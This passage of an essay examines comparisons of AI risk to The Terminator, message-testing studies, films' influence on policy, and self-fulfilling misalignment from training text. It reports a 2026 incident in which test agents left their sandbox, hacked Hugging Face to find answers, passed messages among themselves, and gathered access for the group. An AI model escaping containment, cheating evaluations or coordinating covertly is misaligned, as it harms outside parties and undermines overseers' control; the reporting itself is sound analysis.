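A low p-value means that a change this large would be unusual if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. Only the fall in seriousness in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

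In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes announced that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", so she was not trying to promote fears of a takeover. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that nearby harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI. They add that campaigns centred on extinction have not led to sustained public action. Several of them work for campaigning or policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people.

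Participants in the experiments read a few headlines once, which is very different from watching takeover films for years or following months of alarming news. They could also give every harm the highest score, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

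Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at companies and governments and found the distraction claim largely unsupported. One part of the claim is that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Another is that lawmakers concentrate on hypothetical dangers. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

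These few examples can't show how much governments would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive text from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it might do little to stop a capable system from escaping human control.

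## Whether to compare AI risk to The Terminator

People concerned about an AI takeover disagree about what to say when someone mentions *The Terminator*. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked Kelsey Piper whether the danger was "for real". Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that such films had damaged work on the subject. Piper said that anyone who pictures robots with guns and a lone time traveller will find the idea ridiculous.

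skluug, who quotes the exchange, would have answered, "Yes. That is for real." In skluug's view the time travel is nonsense, but the part about AI is what researchers worry about.

Most prominent explainers of AI risk have sided with Piper. In a 2018 interview that skluug also quotes, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneous malice in machines a "cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Future of Life Institute's work on futures, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

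### The premises on each side

The case against the comparison has three premises.

1. People who hear "*The Terminator*" think of machines that suddenly turn malicious.
2. Researchers are worried about something else, mainly capable systems with the wrong goals.
3. People find the film silly, and will think the same of any risk that resembles it.

skluug's case for the comparison also has three.

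1. AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals, which is both the plot of the film and the reason for concern.
2. Denying the likeness is therefore misleading.
3. A famous story about the near-extinction of humanity quickly conveys how much is at stake.

The first objection to the comparison is wrong about the film, since Skynet acts in self-defence, but it may be right about audiences. Few people remember the dialogue, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample why they think Skynet attacked.

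The limited evidence about ridicule doesn't support the critics. The phrase "killer robots" made no significant difference in Young and Carpenter's survey, and few of the Budapest students dismissed science fiction as entirely unrealistic. But neither study compared an explanation of AI takeover that mentioned a film with one that didn't.

Both sides may also overestimate how often people think of the film, since very few people in Brewer's survey named it when asked what AI brought to mind. People who write about AI risk probably encounter the comparison far more often than the public does, because it comes up in headlines and interviews.

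skluug's first premise is true but thin. The same two statements fit *Colossus*, *The Matrix* and the Hyperion novels equally well, and they don't explain how a system would come to have different goals or how it would gain power. On the second point the film is a poor guide, because Skynet's builders give it the weapons.

skluug does consider some of the differences. The film's machines are not especially clever, so skluug suggests that the real risk is better described as "worse than Terminator". Christiano's scenario of many systems failing together might seem much less violent, and the journalist Dylan Matthews presented it that way in a Vox article that rejected the comparison. But Christiano later explained that AI systems seeking "influence" might seek control of the military, which brings the scenario closer to the film. The more recent models of gradual disempowerment, and of a few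 people seizing power with obedient AI, remain a poor fit, since no machine has to rebel in either.

skluug suspects that explainers reject the comparison because they don't want to sound crazy, and then persuade themselves that the film is unlike the risk. This is a guess about motives, and Piper may just have been thinking of the robots and the time traveller, which take up most of the film. But a flat denial can mislead people whatever the motive. Someone who hears that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then that a machine might kill everyone, could reasonably wonder how the two differ.

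Part of the dispute comes from not distinguishing between bringing up the film and responding when someone else has. Yglesias's listeners had just heard the clip, so Piper could not keep the film out of their minds, but an editor choosing a photograph for an article can avoid evoking it. A writer could consistently leave the film out of an explanation and, when somebody else mentions it, say which parts are plausible. For instance, a computer system might well act against its operators because they stood in its way, but the long war between armies is there to make a good film.

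### Four mistakes an audience can make

The comparison could make some misunderstandings worse and others better, so it matters which one a listener is likely to have.

Piper fears that listeners will mistakenly dismiss AI risk as absurd because it resembles a silly film. A film can combine impossible events with possible ones, so even if nobody can travel through time, people may still be unable to control a very capable AI. Avoiding the comparison may not help much. skluug argues that people find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, and an explainer who believes that this could happen has to say so eventually.

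Many people in the British survey thought AI meant robots. Someone who thinks this and sees no armed robots in the street may conclude that the danger is far off. The *Terminator* pictures that annoyed Yudkowsky probably encourage this mistake because they show a metal skeleton. Skynet would be a better example, though it is hard to show in a picture, because it is a computer network that does most of its killing with missiles that people built.

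Comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* should help counter the assumption that someone can pull the plug. In *Terminator 2*, the operators try to shut Skynet down, and the attempt starts the war. The film is less useful for explaining why a shutdown might fail in reality. Skynet has nuclear missiles, whereas a real company might not notice that anything was wrong, or might depend on the system too heavily to turn it off.

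Comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* may lead people to expect an obvious warning. Skynet's war begins at a known minute with nuclear explosions. People who expect something similar may ignore less dramatic signs of danger and take each quiet year as evidence that the concerns were unfounded. Gradual disempowerment would have no single starting point, and even a rapid takeover might begin with a system behaving well because it was not yet in a position to do otherwise.

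### July 2026 and "Skynet Day"

In the summer of 2026, the press applied the comparison to a real incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

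Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Observers told Booth that the incident was the first real case of loss of control. It doesn't meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI regained control without great difficulty once it knew what was happening. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that the same behaviour could have done much more harm inside a hospital or a power grid.

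Reporters immediately compared the break-in to science fiction. A journalist at Fortune (2026) called Hugging Face's 23-page account a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". The Associated Press report *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for July 22, when people around the world were taking in the news. It also compared the break-in to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors learn to open a door.

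The label was right in some important ways. Software with no body had harmed an outside company, though nobody had told it to and its developer had not foreseen the harm. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

The comparison to The Terminator was misleading about the models' motive. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on July 21, that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. There was no sign of a wish to survive or to harm anybody. According to the August account, the test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating,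 but they believed that the marking system would also check how they got it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. The marking system made no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

Other reporters corrected the impression of malice, but perhaps went too far. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, pointed out that "rogue", a word in many headlines, suggests rebellion. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told him that the system had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. That was a fair reading of what was known on July 22. OpenAI later reported that some agents had stopped working on their own problems and begun collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. That behavior is much closer to instrumental convergence than to ordinary cheating.

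There were many agents, rather than the one mind with one plan that the name "Skynet" also suggests. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, but they also interfered with one another. One agent recognised that it should not harm an outside company's systems and paused, and another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

"Day" may be the most misleading part of the label. The main dates, most of them from OpenAI's August account, are these:

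- **May 12:** An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal system during training.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- **July 5:** Security staff respond to a fault that the agents' activity has caused. They later rebuild the system, which happens to erase the messages, but the leaders of the response do not know how significant the messages are.
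- **July 8:** Agents start exchanging messages again.
- **July 11:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion.
- **July 19:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it begins stopping the tests.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

The intrusion was over by "Skynet Day". People could most easily have prevented it in late May, when a team at OpenAI had the warning but the people who needed to understand it failed to. This is OpenAI's account of its own failures. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

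All four mistakes look different after this incident. It involved no robots. Pulling the plug worked, but OpenAI did not realise it needed to until eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. There were warnings for weeks, but they were far from obvious. The idea of a takeover also sounds less absurd now that a machine has got out of a laboratory, although none has taken over the world.

Kellman and Bahr themselves wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", which is more careful than the label. They also quote an internet user who said Skynet had arrived as Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says human analysts examine the targets independently. If "Skynet" covers both a targeting tool that people use in war and a group of agents cheating on a test, a listener can't learn from the word what went wrong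 in either case.

### What message tests have measured

No published experiment seems to have tested the *Terminator* comparison. Researchers have tested other messages about catastrophic AI risk, mostly by asking people for their opinions immediately after they read or watched one.

In early 2023, Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, ran a test in which each participant saw one news article or video about the danger from AI (*Paper Summary*). For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned people to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or nothing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

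| Test | Participants | Measure | Before, or without the message | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch people | Average estimated chance that AI causes human extinction within a century | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans in four groups | Share who rated the existential risk "extremely high" | 2% | 9% (fearful article) |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at the talk | Average estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |

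Johanna's experiment has the strongest design of the three because it has a control group. In the other two, people answered the same question shortly before and after hearing a warning, and some may have raised their answer because they could tell what the organisers hoped for. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

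In Johanna's experiment, the fearful article did most to raise perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development, but readers found it less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may have caused the differences.

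A message that changes someone's estimate may still not get them to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes and repeatedly showed people four at a time, asking which would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest and those about existential risk ranked lowest. This method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest could still have some effect, and it records what people say they would do rather than what they actually do. The result is compatible with the other tests, because a person can come away thinking that extinction is more likely and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs.

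Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. They also think films give people a reference point for loss of control but lead them to associate it with superhero villains. These explanations are reasonable and draw on other research, but the message test did not check any of them.

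The only test that involves the July incident is also the least formal. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in late July, the script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from the heads of AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August round, the company replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer thought the future risks implausible.

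Most of these participants had not heard of the incident, so they had missed "Skynet Day". Once they heard about it, they began naming films themselves, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*. The new script included an open admission that the risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted them. If so, the admission at least did not stop people from taking the risk seriously, though Piper might have expected it to.

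But Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effect was. It also changed several parts of the script between rounds, so the effects of the admission, the real example and the other changes can't be separated. The message also called for companies to have a "kill switch", which is a sensible rule but might encourage one of the four mistakes, because it could leave listeners thinking that a switch is enough.

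Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners who want those policies may not need to settle whether to compare AI risk to *The Terminator*.

Both "never mention *The Terminator*" and "say that it's like *The Terminator*" therefore remain untested advice. Researchers could test them without much difficulty by giving all participants the same short explanation of AI risk and randomly adding a sentence that accepts the comparison, rejects it or says which parts hold, or adding nothing. They could then ask participants whether the risk is absurd, whether it requires robots, whether someone could just switch the system off and whether there would be a clear warning. Asking again a month later would show how much of the effect lasted.

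Methods suitable for testing the comparison already exist. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment on wording and pictures within a nationally representative survey, but they measured support for AI rather than understanding of the risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveys people before and after they read a packet of texts. It includes a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to check that a single reading can change opinions enough for the survey to detect.

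### Other comparisons, scenarios and new fiction

No obvious alternative to *The Terminator* deals with all four mistakes. HAL in *2001* has no robot army and resembles a system with the wrong priorities because it puts its mission ahead of its crew, but the surviving astronaut manages to disconnect it. *Colossus* better shows why switching off an AI might fail, and "The Machine Stops" better shows how people get used to warnings. However, far fewer people know either of them, and familiarity was skluug's main reason for using a film.

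Real examples can't be dismissed as fiction. OpenAI's August account describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Nobody would suspect the agent of malice, and the example briefly shows how a system can do what earns a reward instead of what people wanted. On its own, though, it makes the problem seem harmless. The Hugging Face break-in would probably make a good second example because it shows that similar behaviour can hurt outsiders. It can't show that a takeover is likely, and a speaker who lets the audience think so is misusing it, much as others misuse fiction.

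Realistic scenarios are another option. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025. It describes, with dates, how AI systems that speed up AI research could lead to catastrophe, and it has a second ending in which people slow AI development. The dates let readers check the story against events, and the two endings make it harder to mistake for a prophecy. But such a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true exactly, and a reader who sees one event fail to happen on time may dismiss the whole argument.

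Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that *AI 2027* works on the general public, because the exponential growth it describes makes it feel unrealistic, but they offer no test of the scenario itself. *The As-If Machine* (2026) provides some indirect support for using scenarios in general. It found that distant policy risks felt closer to people who read scenarios an AI system had tailored to them. Its two experiments, which aimed for 300 people in each group, were about science funding and satellites. We don't know whether scenarios about AI takeover would have the same effect, and a risk can feel closer without readers getting better at judging how likely it is.

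Some campaigners have focused on reaching more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to collaborate on had 1.6 million. A popular presenter can therefore bring an audience, but view counts don't measure what viewers understood or whether they came away with any of the four mistakes.

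The Future of Life Institute has tried to get different stories written by running a competition in which teams imagine futures with friendly AI and by helping to organise a contest for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. In one entry to the first competition, a central AI shares out goods equally. Javorsky says people can't steer towards a good future they haven't imagined, and Vicsek and Pinter interpret the imagination gap in the same way.

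Such stories might fill that gap, but they have a different purpose from a warning. A viewer could come away with a much clearer idea of a good future without learning how a system might end up with the wrong goal. The contest entries also still need dramatic conflict. The winning script's plot centers on a murder, even though it is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally.

Fiction could explain the risk more accurately than *The Terminator* does, but the writer would have to find drama in the parts films usually leave out. A faithful film of the July incident would begin in May, when a team noticed that some programs were leaving each other notes, and the people in charge would not understand what that meant for most of the next eight weeks.

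## When films reached governments

A film that leaves public opinion unchanged could still influence policy if the right official watches it. The best-documented case is *WarGames*, a 1983 thriller that President Ronald Reagan saw the day after it opened. Many writers credit it with the first American policy on computer security, but even in this case, work on the policy had largely begun before the screening.

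Fiction could change what a government does, when it acts, or only how officials talk about its actions. The cases below are evidence for different effects.

| Fiction | Government action | Most likely effect | Evidence of an effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | US computer-security directive, 1984 | The president's attention, perhaps timing | Moderate |
| *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* | US search for asteroids, 1998 | Perhaps easier political support | Weak |
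| *The Terminator* | US debate on autonomous weapons, 2016 | Language | None |
| *Frankenstein* and Asimov's laws | European Parliament resolution on robots, 2017 | Language, perhaps framing | Weak |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | US executive order on AI, 2023 | Possibly some added worry | Very weak |

### WarGames and the computer-security directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on June 4, 1983. Its co-writer Lawrence Lasker, who had known the Reagans since childhood, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan.

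Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes what happened next, using interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan put down his index cards and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to memos and studies that ended 15 months later in a directive, NSDD-145, which put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting the country's computers.

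Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had worried about this for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), a declassified NSA history, describes a 1972 security test in which an attacker at a distant terminal took control of a military intelligence system. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981.

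Ware also advised the film's writers. When they doubted that a boy could reach NORAD by telephone, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The film therefore brought the president a warning that an expert had been giving for 16 years, so there was better reason to act on it than on most films.

Without mentioning *WarGames*, Johnson attributes the directive to Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, worry about computer break-ins, and a group of White House staff, led by Kenneth deGraffenreid, who wanted a larger role for the NSA. Johnson's list is not entirely reliable, since it includes the exposure of the Walker spy ring in 1985, after Reagan had signed the directive.

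A CIA note attached to an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that deGraffenreid had called together a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. According to the note, adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope.

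If the film influenced the policy, that addition is the most likely result. The timing fits, but the NSA had its own reasons to want computers included, and the note doesn't mention the film.

Computers were also nearly dropped from the draft again. According to CIA (1983) correspondence that runs into February 1984, the agency's deputy director got them removed, and the NSA then produced a new draft with the provisions the CIA had opposed. The CIA probably wouldn't have tried this if everyone involved had thought the president was insisting on computer security, so by then the dispute seems to have been between the agencies themselves.

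The film may also have had an indirect effect through the press. The director of the NSA (1983) told staff that November that recent media attention had increased concern about computer security, and that the concern was well founded. But the press also had a real case to write about, because that summer the FBI had tracked down a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

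The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), replaced Carter's directive but continued the programmes begun under it. Some directive of this kind would probably have appeared without *WarGames*. Reagan's question may have made it appear sooner or helped to get computers into it, and there is good evidence that the film brought the subject to the attention of the president and his military chiefs. The new directive gave a spy agency power over the security of civilian computers. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman, objected to this, and in 1987 Congress gave most of that job to a civilian agency.

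*WarGames* also reached Congress directly. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and that lawmakers described it as realistic. The provisions they passed in 1984 led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on the subject. Lawmakers therefore used the film to explain the problem, though that doesn't mean it changed anyone's vote.

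None of this policy dealt with the film's AI. The NORAD computer in *WarGames* can't tell a simulated war from a real one and tries to launch the missiles itself. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the writers he liked their message about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. But NSDD-145 concerns interception and unauthorised access. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims that the Americans put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he gives no evidence. So the strongest case of a film influencing computer policy is about hacking, and we can learn little from it about whether a takeover story can do the same.

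### The asteroid films

skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, on how asteroid tracking won political support. People had seen a comet hit Jupiter, and then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made what Ord calls "quite a splash". Support for tracking came at the same time and stayed bipartisan. skluug sees this as a reason for people worried about AI to use films, but Ord was not optimistic that other risks could repeat the success.

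David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that advisers on both films hoped to reduce the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth. Kirby says the films made the subject more respectable and led to public hearings. He counts both films, along with the epidemic films *Outbreak* and *Contagion*, as examples of the "WarGames Effect", his term for scientists using a film to get an issue taken seriously.

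The dates make the films look less important:

- **1992:** A NASA group reporting at Congress's request proposes a network of telescopes to search for asteroids.
- **July 1994:** Fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. A House committee asks NASA for a plan to find the larger objects that come near the Earth within ten years.
- **March 1998:** Astronomers briefly report that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and withdraw the warning a day later.
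- **May 8, 1998:** *Deep Impact* opens.
- **May 21, 1998:** NASA tells a House subcommittee that it will find 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within ten years.
- **July 1, 1998:** *Armageddon* opens.

*Armageddon* opened too late to have caused NASA's commitment. *Deep Impact* had been out for less than two weeks when NASA made it, and the target closely followed what the House committee had asked for in 1994, years before either film. The films could still have made the programme easier to defend afterwards, which is closer to what Ord claims, but the comet and the false alarm would have helped too.

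Fiction had a clearer influence on the name. The 1992 group called its proposal Spaceguard, after the asteroid-watching system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973).

Asteroids were also an easier problem for governments to tackle. Astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits, so NASA could promise to find a certain percentage of them by a certain date. Someone who leaves a film worried about an AI takeover can't ask Congress for anything equivalent, which may be a reason to share Ord's doubt.

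### The Terminator conundrum

In January 2016, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an audience in Washington that the world would soon face what he called the "Terminator Conundrum". According to *Vice Chairman*, Garamone's official report of the talk, Selva was asking what happens when a machine that can kill runs on artificial intelligence, and how people would know what was in its "mind". Selva returned to the subject in August, and Garamone (2016) opened the Pentagon's news report on that talk by suggesting that the idea behind the *Terminator* films might not be so far-fetched.

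American policy was already in place. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) reports that by the August talk the military had decided against fighting with weapons that select whom to kill on their own. The international debate had also begun before Selva spoke. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, notes that autonomous weapons had been rising on the United Nations' agenda since 2013, and that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed a letter in 2015 warning of an arms race.

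Selva's phrase named a question people were already discussing, and others in defence adopted similar wording. The analyst Paul Scharre, for example, gave a slide presentation on autonomous weapons titled *The Terminator Dilemma*. The wording also encouraged exaggeration. In July 2017 Selva told a Senate committee that the military should keep its ethical rules to avoid unleashing robots "that we don't know how to control". IBTimes UK's headline, *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*, added sentience, which the quoted remark doesn't mention.

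The way officials talk about AI can matter even if it doesn't change the rules. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that defence officials' talk of Terminators may obscure the duller ways AI will affect war, such as processing data and supporting decisions. Selva spent part of his January talk on such uses. He wanted learning algorithms to sort through an intelligence database too large for analysts and point out what had changed. "Terminator" is a poor description of such a system, although the system's errors could also get people killed.

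However, there is no sign that the phrase misled policymakers, and the words "killer robots" did not significantly change the public's answers in Young and Carpenter's survey.

After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, Kellman and Bahr reported that American officials still sometimes frame the ethical debate over military AI in *Terminator* terms. But the official they quote is Selva, speaking ten years earlier. A good recent case from a legislature would have to involve a lawmaker who changed a bill or a vote after seeing a film, and their article doesn't include one.

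### The European Parliament's robot resolution

On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm. The resolution begins with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Karel Čapek. It credits Čapek with coining the word "robot", although he credited his brother Josef.

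It also cites Asimov's laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself if the first two laws allow it. The Parliament treated these laws as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, rather than to the robots themselves, because nobody can turn the laws into computer code. This reading is sensible, since an instruction not to harm anyone does not specify what counts as harm.

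The references are in the official text, so they don't depend on an aide's memory. Their effect is less clear. An EU-funded research project had published guidelines on robot law in 2014, and the Parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robotics in 2015. Most of the resolution concerns ordinary legal matters such as liability, insurance and registration, and would make just as much sense without the opening.

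Fiction may have influenced one of the resolution's proposals, which asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they thought science fiction had distorted its supporters' view of robots. But the signatories were guessing at the drafters' reasons. The drafters could instead have got the idea from company law, which has long treated companies as legal persons so that they can be sued. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not create electronic persons, so even if fiction inspired the proposal, it did not change the law.

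### Mission: Impossible and the 2023 executive order

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David one weekend in 2023. On October 30 he signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government.

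The story comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's wording implies that Biden was already worried, and he didn't say that the film changed anything in the order.

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), the AP report that carried the remark, gives a much fuller account of what led to the order. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. In June he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Companies had already made voluntary safety commitments. Biden had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard that three seconds of someone's voice was enough to clone it. The report connects these fakes, not the film, with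 the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated material.

The June meeting came before the film reached cinemas on July 11, the release date given by the radio station WFMK. Some outlets went further than Reed had. WFMK called the order "partially inspired" by the film, and two days after the AP story, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign it. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible*, reversed the order of events. All three outlets relied on the same sentence from Reed.

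### Why these stories survive

A president who acts after watching a film makes a better story than a working group that revises a directive from 1977. Bostrom's good-story bias concerns predictions, but the same preference could affect which explanations of past events people repeat. Reporters also have little reason to write about an official who watched a film and did nothing.

Reagan's case shows how much of the record could be missing. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the *WarGames* screening, says the Reagans watched films with their staff at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, starting with their first weekend there. By September 1984 Reagan had also issued well over a hundred national security directives. With so many of both, a few would match by chance. The asteroid films also have a forgotten predecessor, *Meteor* (1979), which people rarely credit with changing any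 policy.

Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, saying the president's views predated the films he saw at Camp David. But he also thinks *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. Both could be true, since a film can strengthen a view someone already holds.

The evidence that *WarGames* influenced policy looks stronger than it is because accounts repeat the same source. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, but it relies on Kaplan's book for what happened at the White House, as MEL Magazine largely does. MEL Magazine also wrongly states that privacy concerns prevented the committee planned in NSDD-145 from ever forming. Johnson describes the committee at work, with its secretariat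 in NSA offices.

Officials may also leave a film out of the record to avoid looking foolish. According to Kaplan, some lawmakers who heard Reagan describe *WarGames* were trying not to smile. An official drafting a directive a few months later would have had little reason to mention the film, so its absence from the surviving papers is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

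## What language models learn from stories about AI

Developers train language models on text that includes takeover stories, so these stories may affect how AI systems behave as well as what people believe about them. Self-fulfilling misalignment means that a model behaves worse because its training text describes AIs behaving badly. The AI researcher Alexander Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, called for experiments to test the idea. Turner's example of a harmful text was a blog post rather than a novel, and it predicted that powerful models will probably have bad goals.

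### How a description becomes behaviour

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts what comes next in a text and is adjusted to predict better. It picks up facts this way, because knowing that Paris is in France helps it predict sentences about Paris. It also learns what to expect of characters. A model can better predict HAL's next line in *2001* if it has learned that HAL stays polite and won't open the door.

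At this stage the model will continue any text, including text about itself. If someone writes "You are an AI assistant" and describes a dilemma, the model continues with whatever its training makes likely, and most of what it has learned about AI assistants comes from what people have written about them. Developers then turn the model into a product such as Claude or ChatGPT through post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and reward good answers. But post-training can't cover every situation, and where it doesn't, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier.

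Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a small example of a model acting out a description in its training text. Researchers trained the model on text with lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

### An experiment with four kinds of training text

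Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four language models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes them far smaller than today's leading models. The four mixtures were:

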